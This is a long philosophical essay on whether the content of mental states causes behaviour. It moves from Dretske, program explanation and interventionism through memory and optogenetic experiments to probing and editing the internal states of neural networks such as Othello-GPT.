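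Even for habits, many critics felt that Dretske had answered the wrong question. According to Figdor's *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), they complained that he explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, when they wanted to know what content contributes each time someone acts. Ludwig adds that if we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his actions by his reasons, although he would have no history of learning. Dretske would have to say that the man has no beliefs, which is hard to accept, especially if you imagine being him.

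Ludwig's most damaging objection is about timing. According to Dretske, the commuter's state represents rain only once learning has given it control over her behaviour, so its content can't explain how it gained that control. It gained control because it indicated rain while she was learning, and indicating rain is not the same as representing it, since a state can represent rain when there is none. Even if citing the content is a way of pointing to this earlier fact, we could cite the fact directly and leave out the content.

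This objection succeeds given Dretske's definition of content. He can still say that a relation between the commuter's brain and the weather helped to shape her brain, and this relation is part of what gives her belief its content. But even while she was learning, each part of her brain responded only to signals from its neighbours.

### Making sure that some cause is present

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed in 1988 that a property can help to explain an effect without producing it. One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond, and that collision cracks the flask. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have broken the flask soon afterwards, because boiling water contains so many fast molecules. The water's temperature helps to explain the crack because it makes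 such a collision almost certain, although the temperature doesn't itself break the glass.

Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that suitable electrical events will occur but does not itself move any electrons. A belief could work the same way. If the commuter believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, some neural state or other will move her hand towards the umbrella. Dennett's Martian misses that we can rely on this result even though the neural details might differ from one morning to the next.

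Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the account works for "higher-level" properties but not for "higher-order" ones. As the distinction is usually drawn, the temperature of the water is a higher-level property, since it belongs to the water as a whole and depends on what the molecules are doing. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Many philosophers think that believing something is a higher-order property, that of being in some state with the right causes and effects. If so, boiling water is a poor model for belief. Saying that the commuter is in some state that tends to make people take umbrellas may only repeat that a suitable cause is present, without explaining what ensures that cause.

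Jackson and Pettit accept that a property like temperature or belief has only "causal relevance", and they reserve "causal efficacy" for the properties that produce an effect. Causal relevance is a weaker notion than Kim had in mind, so he could agree with everything they say about the flask and still deny that beliefs produce any effects. Program explanation gives us a good reason to mention content in explanations, but on their account the neurons, not the content, move the arm.

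### Content that resembles what it represents

O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, tries to connect content more closely to the mechanism. He begins with a fault in one of Dretske's examples, a thermostat containing a strip of two metals. The strip bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. Dretske says that manufacturers use the strip because it indicates the temperature. But a strip that cooled with the room and kept its shape would respond to temperature too, but never turn on the furnace. And if the strip's curvature happened to match the temperature without the temperature bending it, the thermostat would still work. O'Brien concludes that the match between curvature and temperature explains what the thermostat can do.

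He calls this match second-order resemblance, because the relations among the vehicles mirror the relations among the things they represent. Suppose the strip's tip moves 2 mm at 20°C, 4 mm at 18°C and 6 mm at 16°C. The movements are ordered and spaced in the same way as the temperatures, even though a movement of 4 mm does not itself resemble a temperature of 18°C. Likewise, a brain could represent a tomato without containing anything red or round.

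Resemblance is easy to find, however. The strip's movements would also match the depth of water in a suitable tank. Nelson Goodman pointed out that the Duke of Wellington and his portrait resemble each other equally, yet the Duke does not represent the portrait, even though it may represent him. O'Brien answers that representation involves a vehicle, an object and an effect on the vehicle's user. In a mind, this effect is a change in how the system tends to behave towards the object. The thermostat's behaviour connects its strip to the air in the room, and the resemblance then determines which temperature each position of the strip represents.

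The proposal does identify something that the soprano's words lack, since the structure that closes the switch in the thermostat also matches the temperature. The shape of a word has nothing to do with its meaning, so we could swap "rain" and "sun" throughout English and everyone could carry on as before.

But the resemblance doesn't close the switch. If someone connected the same device to a water tank, as Dennett imagined, its strip would represent a water level, and a 4 mm movement would have the same effect on the switch. The resemblance explains why turning on the furnace when the strip is in that position keeps the room warm. Like Shea's explanation of why the jay finds its food, it explains success, not movement. O'Brien says there is a "large question mark" over whether his solution extends from thermostats to complex minds.

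He also assumes more than he seems to in setting up the problem. He says that three common claims cannot all be true: that mental states cause behaviour because of their content, that the brain's intrinsic properties do not determine this content, and that the brain causes behaviour because of its intrinsic properties. But these claims are consistent if we can describe the causes of the same behaviour in both mental and neural terms, as Davidson thought. They conflict only if the brain's intrinsic properties rule out any other cause, which is what Kim's argument was meant to show. If we reject that argument, we don't need resemblance to avoid a contradiction. Anyone who accepts it will want content to be identical to an intrinsic property of the brain, but resemblance is a relation between the brain and something outside it.

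## Does changing what a system represents change what it does?

Interventionism, a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward published in 2003, is based on tests like the soprano's, in which she changes the words and keeps the pitch. As Woodward explains in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007), some theories of causation focus on the process that connects a cause to its effect, while others, including interventionism, focus on what makes a difference to the effect. An interventionist can therefore ask whether the commuter would leave her umbrella at home if she stopped expecting rain, without first knowing how an expectation could move an arm.

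### What counts as an intervention?

Suppose doctors want to know whether penicillin helps people recover from an infection within two weeks. They run a randomised trial, deciding by lot who gets penicillin and who gets a placebo. Otherwise, the people who took penicillin might have been less ill to begin with. If 80 out of 100 people recover with penicillin and only 50 out of 100 with the placebo, the drug probably made the difference.

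On Woodward's definition, *X* is a cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probability of *Y*, while everything that isn't on the path from *X* to *Y* stays fixed. Eronen lists the conditions that an intervention has to meet:

1. It causes the change in *X*. In the trial, the lot must actually affect who takes penicillin.
2. Nothing else contributes to the change in *X*. Patients in the placebo group must not get penicillin somewhere else.
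3. It affects *Y* only through *X*. If the nurses who hand out the penicillin also clean the patients' wounds, the cleaning might explain the recoveries.
4. It is not correlated with other causes of *Y*. The penicillin group must not also be younger, for example.

These conditions distinguish causes from mere signs. The philosopher Michael Rescorla gives an example in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but if we move the light, the shadow changes and the flagpole doesn't. By contrast, heating the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so the temperature helps to explain the pressure even if we know nothing about the mechanism.

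Some philosophers object that the definition is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. But the doctors can know that handing out pills causes people to swallow them without already knowing whether penicillin cures infections. Eronen instead argues that we should judge the theory by how useful it is to scientists, and that it helps them tell causes from correlations.

### Would Jim go to the cafeteria?

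In Eronen's example, Jim tells Jane he is going to get some coffee. Jane knows he thinks there is a fresh pot in the kitchen, so she predicts he will go there. She can also predict that if he thought the coffee had run out, he would go to the cafeteria instead.

She could test this by telling him that the pot is empty while leaving it full. If he then goes to the cafeteria, the coffee can't explain the change, because it is still in the kitchen. But she has to watch for other effects of her remark. Jim might suspect that she wants the kitchen to herself and go to the cafeteria out of politeness. The remark would then have changed what he did without changing what he believed about the coffee, so it would fail the third condition.

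Eronen argues that beliefs attributed from the intentional stance can be causes in this sense, even if individual beliefs don't correspond to identifiable brain states. Interventionism requires only a clear idea of what changing the cause would involve. For example, a newspaper's editorial policy can affect how its readers vote, although the policy isn't an object in the newspaper's offices.

Eronen also argues that we have good reason to think something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways. The North Atlantic Oscillation is a pattern of changes in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores. Nobody could trace its relation to the movements of individual air molecules, but it shows up in many separate measurements and climate models. He thinks beliefs could be real in the same way.

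This supplies the theory of causation missing from Dennett's footnote about causal powers. Eronen also gives up Dennett's logical behaviourism, which made it hard to see how beliefs could cause anything.

Eronen claims only that beliefs could be causes of this kind, and leaves it to scientists to find out whether they are. Jane's test shows that Jim's behaviour depends on what she says to him, but it would take more evidence to show that his behaviour depends on a belief. If someone told Block's look-up machine that the coffee had run out, its replies would change too, although it doesn't seem to believe anything.

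### Misleading a witness

Eronen cites memory experiments as cases where psychologists have intervened on beliefs. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides of a road accident. The slides showed a red Datsun stopping at a junction, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign.

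The students then answered 20 questions. One was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. The question mentioned the sign they had seen for 95 students and the wrong sign for 100. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they looked at pairs of slides and tried to pick the one in each pair that they had seen before. Of the students asked about the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those asked about the wrong one. Guessing would have produced about 50%.

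Loftus and Schooler (1985) describe three reasons why misled people might choose the wrong sign. The question might have altered their memory. They might never have taken in the sign, and the question filled the gap. Or they might remember the right sign but give the answer they think the experimenter wants. This last possibility is like Jim's politeness, since the question would have changed their answer but not their belief about the sign.

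Loftus and colleagues tested for this with 90 new participants. After the slide test, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and asked each person which sign they had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide, only two now said that they had seen a stop sign but that the questionnaire had mentioned a yield sign.

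Seventeen people is a small group, but there is newer evidence. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a video of an accident staged in the computer game *Grand Theft Auto* and statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again chose the right sign less often. The researchers then gave people four options instead of two and had them bet points on their answers, to discourage them from going along with what they had read. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so a wish to please probably explains part of the original result, but not all.

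Loftus and colleagues said they could not tell whether the new information had replaced the old memory or only competed with it. The difference matters for a theory of memory, but less for whether beliefs affect behaviour, because in either case the participant comes to think the car stopped at a different sign and answers accordingly.

Skinner could still say, without mentioning beliefs, that the question was a stimulus that changed the response to another stimulus, the pair of slides. This is harder to accept given that the effect doesn't depend on a particular form of words. In another of the 1978 experiments, participants saw slides of a different accident, then read a three-paragraph account of it, supposedly by someone who had studied the slides for longer. The account might mention a shovel leaning against a tree where the slides had shown skis. Misleading details like this reduced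 correct choices from 71% to 55%.

Second, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found that misinformation has less effect if the experimenters warn people about it afterwards. The participants have already read the misleading words, so the warning can't change the stimulus, but it does give them a reason to distrust what they read. That should matter if the words work by changing what people believe.

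### A false memory in mice

The memory experiments used words to change people's beliefs, but didn't show what happened in their brains. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) directly manipulated the brain cells that store a mouse's memory of a place.

The researchers used mice whose brain cells could make a light-sensitive protein when active, but only while a drug was missing from the animals' food. They removed the drug and let each mouse explore a box, A. In part of the hippocampus, the cells that were active in A became sensitive to light. The researchers then put the drug back so that no more cells would become sensitive. The next day, they shocked the mouse's feet in a different box, B, while shining light into its brain to reactivate the cells from A.

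When the mice returned to A, they froze, as frightened mice do, although they had never received a shock there. They did not freeze more than usual in a third box, C. The effect didn't appear in mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, or in mice that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. When the researchers instead labelled the cells that were active in C, the mice later froze in C and not in A. In another experiment, mice avoided one of two chambers after the researchers had reactivated the cells that had been active in that chamber while shocking the mice elsewhere.

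The researchers activated cells with light, which presumably changed how those cells affected other parts of the brain. They didn't change a content directly. It is natural to say that the mice falsely remembered being hurt in A, but we could also say that cells that respond to A now make the mice freeze. The researchers themselves say that the reactivated cells served as a conditioned stimulus, like the bell that made Pavlov's dogs salivate.

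This description leaves out why the experiment worked. The researchers chose which cells to activate based on the cells' earlier activity in place A, and the mice later feared A. So the cells' relation to a place predicted the effect of the intervention. Egan could accept this and classify the relation as a correlation, which belongs in the ecological component of the theory. Even if we attribute content to the cells, they may have represented A throughout, while the mouse came to associate A with shocks.

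It is also uncertain how closely the artificial memory resembles a natural one. Robins (2018), in *Memory and Optogenetic Intervention*, points out that light can act on a stored memory trace without the normal retrieval process. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles*, a review of such experiments, says it is unclear whether the artificial memories have the same content as natural recall. The same procedure failed in a neighbouring region, CA1, where about 30% of the active cells were the same in two different boxes, compared with about 1% in the region where it succeeded. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that activity in particular cells can cause fear of a particular place, but it doesn't show that the content of that activity, as distinct from the vehicle, made the difference.

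### Why can't we change only the content?

No experimenter can avoid this difficulty by being more careful. If someone could change what the commuter's belief is about without changing her brain, as in the Twin Earth example, her arm would move in the same way. If the experimenter changes her brain as well, a sceptic can say that the physical change alone caused any difference in how she moves.

In 2009 the philosopher Michael Baumgartner turned this difficulty into an argument against using interventionism to defend mental causes. Eronen presents it, and we can set it out as follows:

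1. A belief causes an action only if some intervention on the belief would change the action while everything off the path between them stays fixed.
2. A belief can't change unless something physical on which it depends also changes.
3. Therefore, nobody can change the belief while keeping everything physical fixed.
4. Therefore, beliefs don't cause actions.

The second premise is that beliefs supervene on physical states, which most philosophers accept. Kim's argument assumed that a mental cause contributes nothing when there is already a sufficient physical cause, but Baumgartner's requires only Woodward's own definition of a cause.

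The usual reply is to change the definition. We can't change the weight of Kim's table while keeping the weights of its top and pedestal the same, but that doesn't mean the table's weight has no effect on the scale. When one variable depends on another in this non-causal way, requiring one to stay fixed while the other changes makes no sense. Woodward therefore revised his theory in 2015 to exempt such variables from that requirement. Eronen adds that scientists already work like this. An economist who studies the effects of payments does not try to keep the underlying physical events the same.

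Baumgartner objected that the revision makes mental causation too easy to establish. If a belief depends on a brain state that causes a movement, then changing the belief by changing the brain state will also change the movement. The revised definition therefore counts the belief as a cause of the movement. No experiment could then show that a belief was idle, because the results would be the same whether it was idle or effective.

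Eronen answers that a belief normally depends on many physical variables, in combinations that vary between occasions. Suppose the commuter expects rain whenever at least two of three neurons are active, and she takes her umbrella whenever she expects rain. Switching the first neuron on or off affects what she does only if exactly one of the other two is active, which is true in two of their four possible combinations. But changing whether she expects rain always affects what she does, whichever neurons change. So changing the belief is a more reliable way to control her behaviour than changing any single neuron.

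Suppose that the first neuron also makes her eyelid twitch. Changing her expectation by switching that neuron also affects the twitch, but changing it by switching one of the other neurons doesn't. The revised definition requires only that some intervention on her expectation change the effect, so it still counts her expectation as a cause of the twitch, and Baumgartner has found a fault in it. A better test would require the effect to change however we change the belief. Her taking the umbrella passes this test and the twitch fails it, so an experiment could show that a belief doesn't cause a particular effect.

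Eronen concedes that once we know every dependence between neurons, beliefs and behaviour, no further experiment could settle whether the belief is "really" a cause. Someone who thinks a cause must produce its effect, not just make a difference to it, can still say that only the neurons are causes. A formal theorist can also accept the example and say that "at least two of the three are active" describes the belief's form. Answering the formal theorist requires looking at how content is related to computation.

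### Can content affect a computation?

In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla (2012) uses interventionism to answer Block's argument that content is causally irrelevant because mental processes respond only to form. In the 3:16 interview, he accepts the argument for ordinary computers, whose states have derived intentionality. If we read an adding machine's numerals from right to left, we change what they represent, but the machine operates as before.

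Rescorla thinks people differ from systems whose contents are assigned by someone else. Suppose he wants some water and walks to the sink. Changing this into a desire for orange juice would require replacing his mental representation of water with one of orange juice, and then he would do something else. Since at least some changes to the content of his desire would change what he does, Rescorla concludes that the content is causally relevant.

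The obvious objection is that the new symbol, not its meaning, changes what he does. Pressing "3" instead of "2" on an adding machine also changes the content of its input, and its output changes as a result. Rescorla replies that mental symbols need not have a form separate from their meaning. In his view, representing water is part of what makes a mental symbol for water the symbol it is. He points out that the definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, doesn't require its symbols to be purely formal.

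If he is right, no purely formal property competes with content to explain his behaviour, but his neurons still do. He needs something like the revised definition, on which his neural states can change along with the content without showing that the content is irrelevant. His argument is therefore a better answer to Block than to Kim.

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, grant the premise Rescorla rejects, that no computation responds to content, but argue that content could still be causally relevant. Their reason is that a single physical state can realise more than one formal structure, as with the gate that computes both AND and OR. Content could therefore help determine which computation a system performs without affecting any step of it.

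Shagrir's robot arm shows the main difficulty with this idea. An engineer can change what a high voltage in the arm represents only by rewiring the sensors, and the wiring already explains how the arm moves, as Egan argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. Content would be more useful if many different wirings gave the voltages the same content and the same effect on the arm's behaviour. Harbecke and Shagrir stay neutral about how higher-level causes relate to physical ones, so they still need an answer to Kim and Baumgartner.

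### Can an attribution be both causal and normative?

In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell says that one of the problems an interventionist has to solve is how reasons can be causes. Part of the answer is that a standard of rationality can suggest which state to attribute, and an experiment can then test whether behaviour depends on that state.

Rescorla gives an example from research on vision. Psychologists often begin by asking how an ideal reasoner would estimate something from uncertain evidence, combining it with what she already expected. Suppose the image on someone's retina suggests that an object is moving at 10 metres per second, but her visual system expects 2. If the evidence and the expectation are equally reliable, the best estimate is 6, halfway between them. This could explain why people sometimes see things as moving more slowly than they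 are.

This describes what an ideal visual system would do, and a real one might work differently. If real perception does work this way, raising the expectation to 6 in an experiment should raise the estimate to 8. According to Rescorla, changing people's expectations about speed does make the same stimuli look faster. The psychologists used a standard of rationality to come up with the idea of the expectation, but their evidence that it affects what people see came from the experiment. Rescorla is not sure whether being subject to such standards is also part of what it is to represent something.

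The same procedure applies to Davidson's question about which of two good reasons moved someone, such as the commuter's expectation of rain or her promise to return the umbrella. We can't use a standard of rationality to tell which one did. If we convinced her that the day would be dry and she left the umbrella at home, we would know that her expectation of rain had made a difference. If either reason alone would have been enough, she would still take the umbrella. We would then have to release her from the promise before testing whether her expectation of rain makes a difference. Woodward's definition allows this, because it requires only that the promise stay the same while her expectation changes.

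An experimenter still has to interpret the commuter to check that the intervention worked. If she says she no longer expects rain, he has to assume she understood the question and is telling the truth. He also has to check that he hasn't changed her other attitudes, such as how much she minds getting wet. So he relies on her being fairly rational during the test as well as before it. But he doesn't decide the result, which depends on whether she leaves the umbrella at home.

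## Do the internal states of neural networks have content that affects their output?

An artificial neural network is a calculation that a computer carries out in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (the activations), combines them using other numbers (the weights) and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers can record every activation in a network, or change a chosen few and leave the rest alone, which nobody can do with the neurons in a human brain.

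Complete access to a neural network's internal states does not make the network easy to explain. A list of activations has no labels showing which numbers, if any, have to do with rain. Similarly, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, according to many authors, even someone who could record and change any neuron in a brain at will might be far from understanding thought.

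### Reading a property off a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To test whether the first layer carries information about the input's language, researchers give the network many sentences, record the layer's activations for each one and label each record "English" or "French". The probe predicts the label from the activations alone, and an algorithm adjusts it after each mistake. If the probe's error rate becomes low enough, the activations carry the information.

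The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a number and add up the results. Suppose a layer has three activations and the probe's numbers are 2, −1 and 0. Activations of (3, 1, 5) give a total of 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, and activations of (1, 4, 5) give 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. The probe might classify the input as French if the total is positive and English if it is negative.

A probe's score depends on the choice of probe and the probe's data as well as on the network (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe how a probe could succeed even if the network doesn't represent the probed property at all. For example, a network might receive the moves of a board game and only keep a record of them. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and use the recorded moves to work out where every piece stands,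 even if the network never does.

For this reason researchers prefer simple probes. If a linear probe can extract some information, the later layers of the network could probably extract it too. But they might not actually do so, just as monkeys' brains might not do anything like the equation that identified faces from the activity of their brain cells.

### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property when a system performs a task:

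1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Researchers use probes to test whether a network's activations carry information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, they intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as one would expect if the property had changed.

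Yetman rejects the third criterion, by which Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman points out that someone with a perfect map of Toronto who always holds it upside down will reliably get lost, and that a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is right only about the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge represents the world but cannot be false.

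These examples are stronger objections to Harding's reason for the criterion than to the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. The map with the wrong streets is wrong even if the driver never turns off the highway. Someone who knows that it is raining has a belief that could have been false. A state that could not be wrong would be a sign of something, as smoke is a sign of fire, and signs of this kind are very common.

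Yetman's objection to tying representation to a single task is stronger. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. If we could say only that she represents the city when walking from the station to the shops, we would explain much less.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

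In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, with no rules, colours or picture of the board. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained it again without games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games that were not in its training data. So it did not work like Block's machine, which finds every reply in a list.

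The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while two-layer probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the two-layer probes were wrong about 26% of the time. An untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so this is some evidence that the probes weren't computing the position from the moves.

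The researchers then tested whether the network used this information. If the probe showed a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until it showed a black one, did the same in the later layers, and let the network finish its calculation. A network that used the information should then predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The researchers counted as errors any legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and any illegal moves included in them. Over 1,000 edits, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, whereas the original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the edited boards. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that could never arise in a legal game, so a network that relied on remembered games would have had none to use. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

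### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfectly accurate.

| Type of probe | Labels | Highest accuracy in any layer |
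|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to both. The earlier linear probes failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe gives each activation the same weight on every turn, so it can't adjust for this switch. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "my piece" works even on a version of the network with only one layer.

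Editing the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" into "mine" by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer. The resulting predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

But the earlier edits, based on black and white, had worked almost as well. So a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the only correct description of a state, or even the best one. "Mine" and "yours" are preferable because a much simpler probe can find them.

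The network's internal board also doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions for these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network may use two methods at once.

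These experiments are better evidence than the false memories in mice, because the researchers could predict the effects of thousands of different edits from the rules of Othello. The edits still changed the vehicle along with any content it had, so Egan could call "board" a gloss on a mathematical function of the list of moves. But the gloss let the researchers predict which moves an edit should make legal without tracing its effect through the weights.

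### Other networks and larger ones

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. It concludes that all seven learned the layout of the board, and reports that their learned features were very similar. This makes it unlikely that the earlier result was a quirk of one network. Shared features are evidence about what information the models contain, but they don't show that each model uses it.

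In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as models get larger and better, their activations become more similar in structure, even when one model handles text and another images. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that even if two networks organise information in the same way, this does not settle what their states represent. They also cite work from 2026 by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that chance similarities become more common as networks grow, and that many of the reported similarities disappear after correcting for this.

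Yetman describes two experiments on language models trained on ordinary text. In the first, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then changed every pairing but kept the relations between the colours the same, as if they had rotated a colour wheel under its labels. The model's score was similar, at 36%, although these pairings were unlikely to have been in its training data. With random pairings, it scored only 13%.

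Researchers found a pattern of activation in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge. So the pattern can affect the output in a way that fits its apparent content. But because a tenfold increase is a drastic intervention, we can infer little from it about how much the pattern contributes to an ordinary answer.

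That pattern was spread over many neurons, the individual units of a network. Early work on image classifiers had suggested that single neurons encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), many researchers came to doubt this as networks grew, and now suppose that features overlap, each spread across several neurons. This hypothesis is about vehicles, and it could be wrong for many neurons. Even a neuron that responded to only one kind of thing could, like the state that makes a frog snap at flies, have several possible contents.

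### Matching a network to a simpler circuit

Editing one square shows that one state affects the output. To show that a network follows a particular procedure, researchers have to compare all the procedure's steps with the network's. Geiger and colleagues do this with causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model (the network) and a simpler one (the procedure) in which matching interventions have matching effects.

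Their example is a test that psychologists give to children and animals. The child or animal sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair is the same as in the second. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple circuit could compute the answer in three steps. *B*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, *B*₂ is set the same way for the second pair, and the answer *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

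Geiger and colleagues compare this circuit with a small neural network that has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. Every unit after the inputs replaces a negative total with 0. If the inputs are *x*₁ to *x*₄, the first hidden layer computes

*h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *h*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁, *h*₃ = *x*₃ − *x*₄, *h*₄ = *x*₄ − *x*₃

so *h*₃ and *h*₄ are both 0 if the second pair matches. The second hidden layer computes

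*k*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄), *k*₂ = (*h*₃ + *h*₄) − (*h*₁ + *h*₂), *k*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *k*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄

and the output unit computes

*y* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄

An output of 0 means "yes" (*C* = 1), and a positive output means "no" (*C* = 0).

In the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The middle column of the table shows an ordinary run on this input. For the last column, an experimenter runs the network on an input whose second pair matches, finds that *h*₃ and *h*₄ are both 0, and copies those values into the run on (0, 0, 1, 0).

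| | Ordinary run | Run with *h*₃ and *h*₄ replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output unit | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 1 |

The simple circuit behaves in the same way. With this input *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so *C* is 0. If we set *B*₂ to 1, *C* becomes 1. The general condition is

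τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the detailed model (the network) and *H* is the simpler one (the circuit). The intervention *i* changes the network, for example by replacing *h*₃ and *h*₄, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the circuit, which in this example sets *B*₂ to 1. "Run" computes the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the circuit's. The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the circuit. This must hold for every intervention in the chosen set.

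If the last two inputs stand for facial expressions, *h*₃ and *h*₄ together meet all three of Harding's criteria for representing whether the faces match. They carry the information, the network uses it, and in the last column they misrepresent two different faces as matching. But this takes the content of the inputs for granted. If the inputs stood for the directions of two arrows, the same hidden values would represent whether the arrows match.

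Geiger and colleagues designed this network by hand. In earlier work, they found the same circuit in a network that had learned the task, but couldn't match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to separate groups of units. To find them, they had to rotate the space of activations, replacing the individual units with weighted combinations of units.

### Clumsy interventions

An intervention on a network must affect the output only through the variable being tested, which is hard when the same activations carry several kinds of information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this problem in the language model BERT. They used sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. If an experimenter changes the activations so that they encode a plural subject, the model should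 prefer "lock". But if the intervention also changes what the activations encode about "keys", she can't tell which of the two changes altered the verb.

Canby and colleagues used separate probes to give each intervention two scores between 0 and 1. Completeness (*C*) measures how fully it changed the intended property, and selectivity (*S*) measures how far it left other properties alone. They combined the scores into a measure of reliability:

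*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.6 has a reliability of 0.72. Every method tested improved one score at the expense of the other, and none was reliable in every layer. Methods that replaced one value with another, such as singular with plural, were much more reliable than methods that tried to erase the property. This is a reason to trust the Othello edits, which also replaced one value with another, but a result about verbs in BERT may not carry over to discs in Othello-GPT.

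An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Yetman points out that the network may have a backup for the state that the experimenter removed.

### Too many circuits fit

Even with perfect interventions, more than one interpretation remains possible. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that also solves the matching task. One part, *D*₁, checks whether the first pair matches. Another, *D*₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies it. No part of this circuit checks whether the second pair matches.

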